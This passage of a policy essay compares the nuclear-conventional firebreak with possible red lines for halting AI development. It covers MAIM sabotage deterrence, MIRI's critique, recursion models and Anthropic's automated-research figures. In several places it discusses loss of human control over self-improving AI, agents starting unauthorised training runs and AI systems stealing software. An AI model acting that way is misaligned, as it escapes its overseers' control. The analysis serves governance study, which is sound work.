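Some American officials had wanted to remove the distinction altogether. In February 1953, at a National Security Council meeting on how to end the Korean War, President Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons against Kaesong. Communist forces had been massing troops and supplies in this 28-square-mile area, which the two sides had set aside to make armistice talks easier. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise even to raise the idea with allies. According to Watts, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted Washington to erode the "false distinction" that set atomic weapons apart.

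Watts finds Dulles's position plausible for as long as only the United States could strike the other side's homeland from a distance. A government with that advantage has much to gain from treating nuclear weapons as ordinary, and can do so at little risk to itself. Dulles's position became harder to defend in the 1960s, as the Soviet Union acquired forces that could survive an American attack and retaliate. Ignoring the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons had become more dangerous for the United States, even though the distinction was no less arbitrary than before.

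The disputes that followed were mostly about whether less destructive weapons would be more tempting to use. In the early 1970s, advocates of "mini-nukes" argued that small, accurate warheads would let NATO defend its territory without destroying it, and critics objected that such warheads would blur the line. The neutron bomb provoked a much larger argument later in the decade. Its designers increased the radiation and reduced the blast, so that NATO could kill Soviet tank crews while doing less damage to German towns. Opponents feared that a president would find it too easy to authorise its use. Supporters answered that the enemy would be more deterred by a weapon it expected NATO to use. President Carter postponed production in 1978, and President Reagan ordered it in 1981.

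In 1993 Congress acted on the worry about blurring by banning research and development that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT. It repealed the ban ten years later at the request of the George W. Bush administration. Critics said the repeal would bring back weapons a president might mistake for ordinary ones. The administration replied that the ban had discouraged useful research and that lifting it did not commit anyone to building a weapon.

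In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, for some of the missiles on American submarines, and the US Navy had deployed it by early 2020. Officials feared that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon if it were losing a war, believing that Washington would have to either give way or make a vastly larger strike. They argued that a smaller American option would remove that belief and so make nuclear war less likely. Critics answered that Russian officers tracking a missile launched from the Atlantic could not tell which warhead it carried. The 1960s argument was also about mistaking the size of a weapon, but now the mistake could happen before the explosion.

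### The side that expects to lose

NATO had earlier relied on tactical nuclear weapons because it feared losing a conventional war. Watts describes how the positions reversed after the Cold War. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American land-based nuclear weapons with ranges under 300 miles withdrawn from overseas bases, and tactical nuclear weapons removed from the navy's ships, submarines and aircraft. Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar reductions a few days later. Both governments then thought the firebreak was far wider than it had been in the 1980s.

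Russia's view changed as its conventional forces declined and its leaders came to see them as inferior to NATO's in the west and China's in the east. In 2000 the US Central Intelligence Agency concluded that very-low-yield nuclear weapons were acquiring new roles in Russia and had powerful advocates there. It reported that Russian officers and nuclear scientists spoke of a new generation of weapons as "blurring the boundaries between conventional and nuclear war". By the time of Watts's study in 2013, Russian doctrine envisaged using a few such weapons to "de-escalate" a conventional conflict by shocking the other side into stopping. In November 2024 Vladimir Putin approved a revised doctrine that allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if it critically threatened Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The previous version had required a threat to the existence of the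 state.

Pakistan's position was similar. It was developing low-yield warheads for battlefield use, while India had adopted a doctrine of rapid conventional attack known as Cold Start. Watts was troubled by the doctrine's assumption that Indian leaders understood what would cause Pakistan to use nuclear weapons. He was less sure about China, which had repeated in 2011 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. He found a passage in a Chinese military textbook suggesting that a nuclear weapon might be used in a local war to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But the book had more than thirty authors, and elsewhere it praised modern conventional weapons for having similar effects without the risk of crossing the nuclear threshold.

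Watts concluded that there are many firebreaks rather than one, because each depends on a particular pair of rivals and on what their leaders think they could lose. His evidence, mostly doctrines, statements and weapons programmes, shows that some governments have planned for limited nuclear use, but plans and threats can also be meant to frighten an opponent. Watts admitted that nobody outside Russia knew how many very small nuclear weapons it had made. He thought it increasingly likely that some state would use a nuclear weapon within ten or twenty years. No state did so in the first ten years, which included more than a year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

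So the line held for decades after the gap in explosive force closed, even as new kinds of small weapons appeared. But keeping it has drawbacks, as Brodie warned, and they are greater for one side than the other. A state with strong conventional forces gives up little by ruling out nuclear weapons, whereas a state that expects to lose a conventional war gives up what may be its best means of preventing one. The weaker state therefore has more to gain from blurring the line, and its threat to cross it is more believable with a ten-ton weapon than with a 20,000-ton one.

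## The view that AI progress has no natural break

Some writers think that nothing in AI development is as clearly present or absent as a nuclear reaction. They expect systems to become more capable in small steps, so a government that had vowed to stop a rival at some dangerous level would find no particular step to object to. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the fullest statements of this position. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. The team shares the aim of MAIM, the scheme for deterrence by sabotage, but doubts that the scheme has a line to enforce.

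### Three tests for a red line

Drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr among others, MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line:

1. The rival cannot do what you want to prevent without crossing the line.
2. You can monitor the line, and so detect a crossing.
3. You can communicate clearly where the line is.

MIRI illustrates its framework with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which does well on all three tests. China could not seize the island by force without a large-scale attack, which everyone would notice and recognize without a definition. Although Washington deliberately leaves its response vague, the event it would be responding to is clear.

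Hendrycks's suggested line, fully automated AI research, does worse. It may pass the first test, if automated research is the only practical route to superintelligence. But a government that waited for it would be reacting as late as possible. By then companies would already be using AI systems to write software unsupervised, a use MIRI counts as acceptable. MIRI sees only a short distance between this use and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. That distance depends on how fast a recursion would run, which experts disagree about.

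A government could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that would make automated research possible. MIRI thinks this would be very hard to monitor. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, for example, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training run. A foreign government would have to track these abilities from outside, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

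Hendrycks and colleagues had answered that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state that needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line cannot obtain them by threatening to sabotage the rival for crossing it. The state could threaten other targets, such as data centres with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but MIRI knows of no precedent for this and thinks states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

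### Why no single step justifies a response

Smooth progress matters most for the third test, because a government must be able to say which step it will not accept. MIRI expects the speed-up AI gives to AI researchers to "increase smoothly over time". Suppose their speed grows by 5 per cent a month. They would be working about 80 per cent faster after one year and about 19 times as fast after five, but each month would differ from the last by only 5 per cent. A government that objected in month 40 would have to explain why it hadn't objected in month 39. Schelling's bargainer had the same problem explaining why he would stop at 49 per cent rather than 48.

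OpenAI's account of its own work fits this view. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human labour. The figure measures effort rather than results, but it could rise to 5 or 50 without passing any obvious place to stop. OpenAI's milestones are also matters of degree. The company says it has achieved an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants an automated researcher that sets its own questions and needs less supervision. A rival that wanted to prevent this would have to choose a minimum acceptable level of supervision.

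Many researchers expect AI to take over AI research gradually. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, most from AI companies or universities, in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression in which AI tools first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects alone. One of them objected to the idea that self-improving AI does not exist today but "one day somebody will try it and get it working". These are expectations from a small, non-random sample (182 people were invited). The participants also disagreed about the route. Those at the leading companies mostly thought incremental improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove,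 and such a breakthrough might produce a jump in progress.

If progress is smooth, AI development seems to meet all five conditions that *Salami Tactics* gives for advancing in slices. Retaliation would be dangerous, since bombing a data centre could start a war. Reversal is unlikely, because developers can copy a trained model and will remember how they made it. Each step is easy, further gains are available, and a company can calm a rival's fears about the future by saying, perhaps truthfully, that its next model is for writing software. An AI company may also take small steps simply because it releases products that way, rather than to avoid a reaction, as governments do in the military cases. A rival would therefore find it harder to treat a small step as the first move in a campaign, which might otherwise have justified a response.

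Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make a similar case by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A state can let its rivals keep nuclear weapons and still know exactly when to retaliate, because the trigger is a launch. For countries that aren't recognised nuclear powers, the line is building a weapon, which Wildeford and Delaney also consider clear. They find nothing in AI as unmistakable as a nuclear strike, and ask where China should draw the line if the United States progresses gradually towards superintelligence. They add that governments now see training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. MAIM would have to change both attitudes, and each uneventful training run makes the next one look more normal.

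In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. This distinction answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's other objections, such as the difficulty of knowing who carried out an AI-enabled attack. It does not help much in deciding where to draw the line, because a state that plans to act first must still decide when to act.

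Gradual progress might also make a line less necessary. Wildeford and Delaney point out that if capabilities never jump, no country may gain a large lead, and they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A government that is six months behind has less reason to fear domination than one that is ten years behind, unless automated research turns a short lead into a long one. But a small gap doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI, since both countries could lose control at the same time.

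### One model, many uses

Enthoven wanted NATO to keep its nuclear forces visibly separate from its conventional ones. Developers cannot easily keep a frontier model's capabilities separate in this way. MIRI argues that frontier capabilities advance in broad, general ways, so a company that builds the world's best programming model will probably also advance AI research, whether or not it means to. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development).

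This worsens the salami problem, because a rival cannot tell which steps matter. If it objects only to projects that aim at automated research, it will miss a programming model that could help with such research. But objecting to every model that could help would threaten ordinary commercial products, which MAIM is meant to spare.

MIRI may overstate how closely the two abilities are linked. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished carrying out experiments from deciding which ones are worth doing, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. A model could then be excellent at programming but a poor researcher. But a line drawn at good research judgement would be even harder to test for. One participant observed that human experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas are valuable.

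### What happened when developers drew lines

AI companies have tried to set capability thresholds for themselves. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a policy that required stricter safeguards for models above certain levels of ability. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, admitted that these levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

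Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution. But it had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and it conceded that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for doing so. It was explaining why it had rewritten its commitments, so it had some reason to stress the difficulty. Still, a foreign government would need a stronger case to justify sabotage, and it would know less about the model than Anthropic did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and international statements remain "largely qualitative and/or capability-based".

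A more exact definition may not help. Some of the researchers interviewed thought that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less it has to do with the danger. Two governments could agree on a score in a programming test, but a harmless model might reach that score and a dangerous one might not. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it. Several researchers also worried about timing. One expected that AI might reach a threshold set today and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", and that the rule would look silly in hindsight.

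A threshold that developers pass without consequence may also weaken the next one. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Manheim compares this to reservoir managers who respond to low water by moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down another five feet. He supports red lines that have political force behind them, but thinks that drawing more lines without that force is at best unhelpful.

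### Moving the line upstream

MIRI concludes that states should stop looking for a line among advanced AI systems and draw one much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Inspectors can count chips, though, because they are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and frontier training needs thousands of them.

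Members of the same MIRI team have since worked out what such a limit might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

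Frontier training requires thousands of chips, far more than 16, so inspectors could miss a few small clusters without missing an attempt at superintelligence.

But the proposed limit would forbid much useful AI. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models already released, took about four and five times the maximum computation to train. People could go on using existing models, and the coalition would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a more capable general model, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They accept these losses because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, but someone who thinks the danger is remote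 will see mostly the losses. They also admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, which is why they set the limit so low.

The margin would not last on its own either. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations could match what had previously taken 10²⁴ after a little over four years, and a single chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms too. Inspectors cannot count research advances as they can chips, so verification would depend on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. The coalition would also have to define dangerous research, and that boundary may be as hard to draw as the ones MIRI rejected.

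### Whether smooth progress rules out a line

The 16-chip limit is arbitrary, since nothing special happens at the seventeenth chip. The page *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a limit of "(say) eight" chips. It argues against trying to find exactly how large a data centre can safely be, because setting the limit too low hampers a few interesting projects, while setting it too high kills everyone.

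Others would accept an arbitrary line much later in development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) criticises the company's threshold for its most dangerous level of self-improvement, a fivefold acceleration of progress sustained for several months. It argues that the threshold has no working definition and that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it took effect. It proposes instead halting development when AI systems succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Two months is no more natural a boundary than three, but the proposal does specify what an independent body would measure.

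Some people who see no usable natural break in AI progress still propose lines. These positions are consistent, because people can choose a number as the line even if smooth progress doesn't provide one.

Hendrycks and Khoja go further and deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable". Neither example is very close to AI. A national blackout would be obvious even if nobody had defined the threshold in advance, and a judge decides when two people disagree about what is reasonable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that threatening sabotage over something as vague as "AGI" would not work. They expect governments to clarify their limits through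 continuing talks and, if those fail, through early acts of sabotage, which would be a dangerous way to do it.

The salami argument needs a further premise to show that no line on AI could hold, namely that governments will respond only to steps that are dangerous in themselves. This is plausible when there is no agreement, but once there is one, a small step can matter because it breaks the agreement. If the agreed limit were 10²⁴ operations, a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ would be hardly more dangerous than one at the limit, but a government that knowingly allowed it would show that it no longer intended to keep the limit, and its rival would have reason to expect larger breaches. The premise would still hold if governments could not agree on a number, could not detect a breach, or would not risk a confrontation over a technicality. MIRI's case against late lines relies heavily on the difficulty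 of detection, which would remain even if AI progress came in jumps that only the developer could see.

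## The view that automated AI research is a break in kind

Hendrycks and colleagues see a break in AI development at the intelligence recursion, when people drop out of the research altogether, and distinguish it from "current AI-assisted AI R&D". Even if an AI assistant writes all the code, a person still has to decide what to try next and whether the results are any good, so the research can't run much faster than people can decide. That limit disappears once AI systems make these decisions too.

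Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer that builds an AI able to do world-class research at 100 times the pace of a person, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Together, the copies would nominally supply the labour of a million researchers. They don't claim that research would go a million times faster, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and they think people might then be unable to follow or oversee it. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, whereas a developer could add AI researchers as fast as it could find chips to run them.

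Hendrycks and Khoja therefore propose the recursion as a red line for MAIM. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had "a huge fleet of AIs" building the next generation with nobody involved. They also use the recursion to answer Wildeford and Delaney, who doubted that a lead of a few months could bring dominance. The country that automated research first might use those months to reach superintelligence. Even its allies would have reason to worry, since it might also lose control of the process. AI systems would be designing their successors with little oversight, and developers could not rehearse the later stages without risking disaster.

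Automated AI research can work as a firebreak only if removing people changes how research progresses and rivals can agree on when that has happened.

### When the loop feeds itself

Research produces better AI, which can do more research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a machine might not set one off.

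Their simplest model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to reach the same capability with half the computation. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find by using up an easy idea, or easier to find by supplying a useful tool. It also makes AI more capable, so AI can contribute more to the search. The outcome depends on how much the monthly output of new improvements rises, in total, when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the number of people and chips stays the same. Economists call this ratio an elasticity.

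If output also rises by 1 per cent, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If output rises by less, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if output rises by more, each takes less time. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes a year.

| Rise in research output per 1% rise in efficiency | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
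| 0.5% | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5% | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

In the top row the loop dies out, and progress slows to a crawl unless the developer adds people or chips. In the bottom row progress accelerates by itself, and mathematically it could double infinitely many times within three and a half years, though something would stop it before then. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the elasticity need not stay constant, so the result might be a spurt of growth that ends when some other input runs short.

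Help from AI can move a project from the top row towards the bottom one. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency would raise research output by 0.3 per cent if people did all the work, and by another 0.5 per cent because it also improves their AI assistants. The total is 0.8, so the loop dies out. If the assistants became useful enough to raise the second figure to 0.9, the total would be 1.2 and the loop would accelerate. The total has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also put it below 1 when they leave out AI's contribution.

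Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate where AI stands now using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 per cent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold gain required. They call the uncertainty vast, but they think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

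So the model has a sharp threshold at an elasticity of 1, but this is different from the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues want. A fully automated project could have an elasticity below 1, in which case its progress would slow down, while a project that still employed people could have one above 1 and speed up. Crossing the threshold would also be almost impossible to notice, because each doubling takes 0.7 per cent longer than the last at 0.99 and 0.7 per cent less time at 1.01.

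Removing people matters for a different reason. When one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can go (Amdahl's law). If people do 10 per cent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go ten times as fast as before. If they do 1 per cent, it can go 100 times as fast. Full autonomy is special because people's share falls to zero and they no longer limit the speed at all.

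The tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't require full automation. If people kept 5 per cent of the work and AI did the other 95 per cent twenty times as fast as before, the project would go slightly more than ten times as fast. A fully automated project would still have to wait for experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of chips and data among the bottlenecks that could weaken the feedback loop.

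According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more of the company's code. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to let AI do the reviewing too.

### A deadline for safeguards

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) propose a more modest use for this stage. They describe the arrival of strong autonomous research ability as a "natural deadline" for safeguards, because several dangers might become severe soon afterwards. Their paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions.

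One of their two thresholds is the point at which AI has automated most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as when the company would lose more by giving up its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, they want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and to be able to catch agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

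The other threshold concerns speed. AI crosses it when it could, within about a year, improve itself or other systems enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. It must be able to do this using less than 100 times the computation of a frontier training run and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Before then, Clymer and colleagues want developers to be ready to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to have protected their software from theft, including by the AI systems themselves. They think AI may never reach this threshold.

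Neither definition requires people to have stopped doing the research. Clymer and colleagues also call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which matters for deterrence. A deadline can be vague if everyone prepares early, and Clymer's group estimates that most of the safeguards need more than two years of preparation. But a government could hardly bomb a data centre because it believed that a rival's engineers would rather lose half of their colleagues than their AI agents.

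### How much of the research AI already does

The evidence so far suggests that companies are handing their research to AI quickly but in stages. If they did it all at once, rivals might at least agree on when it had happened. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

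Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The rise is striking, but we can't tell from two readings six months apart whether it was steady or came in a jump with some new model. A scale like this can also exaggerate sudden change, because if many tasks sit just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a slightly better model will move them all across at once. Anthropic also measured itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. OpenAI's "automated research intern" would also fall short of AL5 because people direct it.

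In November, METR published an outside check, having spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main estimate, that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

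Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

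Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may have exaggerated. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. But even if the staff were right, a gap like this would follow from Amdahl's law, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments and for other people.

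METR also complained in May that Anthropic's argument about risk overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate substantially before full automation. Its November findings support that complaint, since progress had roughly doubled in speed while people remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. The doubling does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic kept adding computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues model what would happen if computation stopped growing.

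Anthropic has set itself a threshold based on the pace of progress, regardless of whether people are still involved. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. In early November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought from reading the public version that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Informed people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, even though it includes a number and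 the company gave METR unusual access.

### Days, months or years

A line at full automation is useful only if rivals have time to respond when someone crosses it. Hendrycks had said that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI replied that others think a recursion could plausibly be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MIRI's David Abecassis estimates days to weeks. They respond that most projections give months to years, but they don't name the projections.

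Nobody has seen a recursion, so neither side can settle this with data, but the feedback model helps show what the dispute is about. In the accelerating case in the table, with an elasticity of 1.5, efficiency grows without limit after about three and a half years if research starts at its old pace. If automation makes research ten times as fast from the first day, this takes about four months, and if it makes research 100 times as fast, less than two weeks. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten doublings would take seven and a half years even if research starts ten times as fast. Ten doublings is somewhat more than the gain in efficiency between 2019 and 2026, on one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use.

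An estimate that superintelligence would follow the first automated researchers within days or weeks assumes that most of AI researchers' extra speed carries over to research as a whole. That would be difficult if important experiments occupied thousands of chips for weeks at a time. An estimate of years assumes that such bottlenecks are severe or that ideas get much harder to find. Any estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many doublings would separate the first automated researchers from superintelligence.

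Even months might leave little time to respond. In an accelerating loop the early doublings take the longest, so much of that time passes when there is least to see. In the four-month example, nearly two-thirds of the time has passed after three doublings. A government would have to notice the change, convince itself that the project had no real human control, choose a target and act. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult either to detect or to rule out an extreme intelligence explosion in advance.

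The gradual handover gives rivals some warning before people are no longer doing the research, but it also makes the danger arrive sooner. Cotra calculates that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. She does not present this as a forecast, but that timeline would leave rivals less time than most governments need to reach an agreement.

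Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line, the inspections that MAIM calls for could help states enforce earlier lines with wider margins. This fallback is reasonable, but it means that the break in kind, if there is one, may come too late to be the place where rivals should stop.

### Whether "fully autonomous" can serve as a zero

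A ban on fully autonomous AI research has the all-or-nothing form that Schelling thought rivals could agree on. Neither rival would have to guess what percentage of automation the other would accept. Scientists from several countries proposed a similar rule in 2024, that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. But Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

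A developer could exploit this by keeping one person to approve each new training run. That person would keep the work out of AL5 on the scale that Anthropic uses, but the research would go almost as fast as without them. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons has no such loophole, because a nuclear weapon counts as nuclear even though it contains conventional explosives.

Human supervision can also become thin without anyone intending to evade a rule. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is already three times the number of copies in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, though these agents are not world-class researchers. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Automated monitors checked their actions, and people received about 50 of the highest-priority cases each week. Anthropic's staff also direct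 the agents and use their results, so their role is much more than nominal. But a foreign intelligence service that saw the same numbers of agents and employees at two companies could not tell at which one people were really in control.

A rule against nuclear use forbids even the first small weapon, whereas a rule against full autonomy forbids only the last step, after AI has taken over 99 per cent of the research. The closest equivalent to "no nuclear use" would be "no AI in AI research", a line that companies crossed years ago.

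Governments could instead specify how much people must do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that might help, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on capital. An agreement might require people to review and understand every major change before a company builds on it. If that review amounted to 5 per cent of the original work and AI could not do it for them, research could never go more than 20 times as fast as before, however many agents a company ran. Governments would still have to choose a number and check that companies complied with it, and a company could ask for 4 per cent, then 3. But each government would have its own reason to want the review done properly, because the review also protects it from losing control of AI systems in its own country.

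## Artificial general intelligence as a treaty threshold

Two governments trying to measure how much AI research humans still do would find much to disagree about. They could try to avoid this by banning the kind of AI they fear. Some people want to prohibit AGI, while others would draw the line later, at superintelligence.

### A ban on the whole category

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Scher and colleagues). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* for stopping AGI as well as superintelligence and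 building AI tools instead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Aguirre for the view that some levels of capability should never be developed, which would imply a treaty with no provision for ending it.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has advantages as a treaty threshold. Many people already know roughly what it means, and it names the danger, whereas a limit on chips needs explaining. A ban on it is also all-or-nothing, like "no nuclear weapons". Supporters don't have to agree on what they fear. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they think people could lose control of AI, but they point out that someone worried about unemployment or war could support it too.

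The lack of an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence might not matter. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties and does not define a nuclear weapon. Its drafters could rely on everyone knowing what one was, because several countries had already exploded them. They also covered "other nuclear explosive devices", so that a government could not evade the treaty by saying its device was for a peaceful use, such as digging canals.

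In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) developed a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a system well enough to decide about it, and tried it on the case for a treaty against superintelligence. They concluded that nobody can describe a future superintelligence as faithfully as an existing system. A government would have to rely on assumptions about what a superintelligence could do and the world in which it would operate.

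They also noticed that the argument for such a treaty leaves out catastrophes that weaker AI might cause, for example if malicious people used it. A ban on AGI would cover more of these dangers. But AGI is much closer to the products that companies already sell, so its definition would matter more.

### What counts as AGI

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Even if "most" means 51 per cent, the work being counted changes over time. When AI makes a task cheap, that task may become a smaller part of the economy, and people may move into jobs that AI does badly. AI could therefore take over one occupation after another and still not do most of the work that people value at the time.

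A great deal of money once depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, applied the term AGI. Their agreement excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached it. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI meant systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. So even with an enforceable contract, the companies had found the term inadequate on its own, and had added first a profit threshold and then outside verification.

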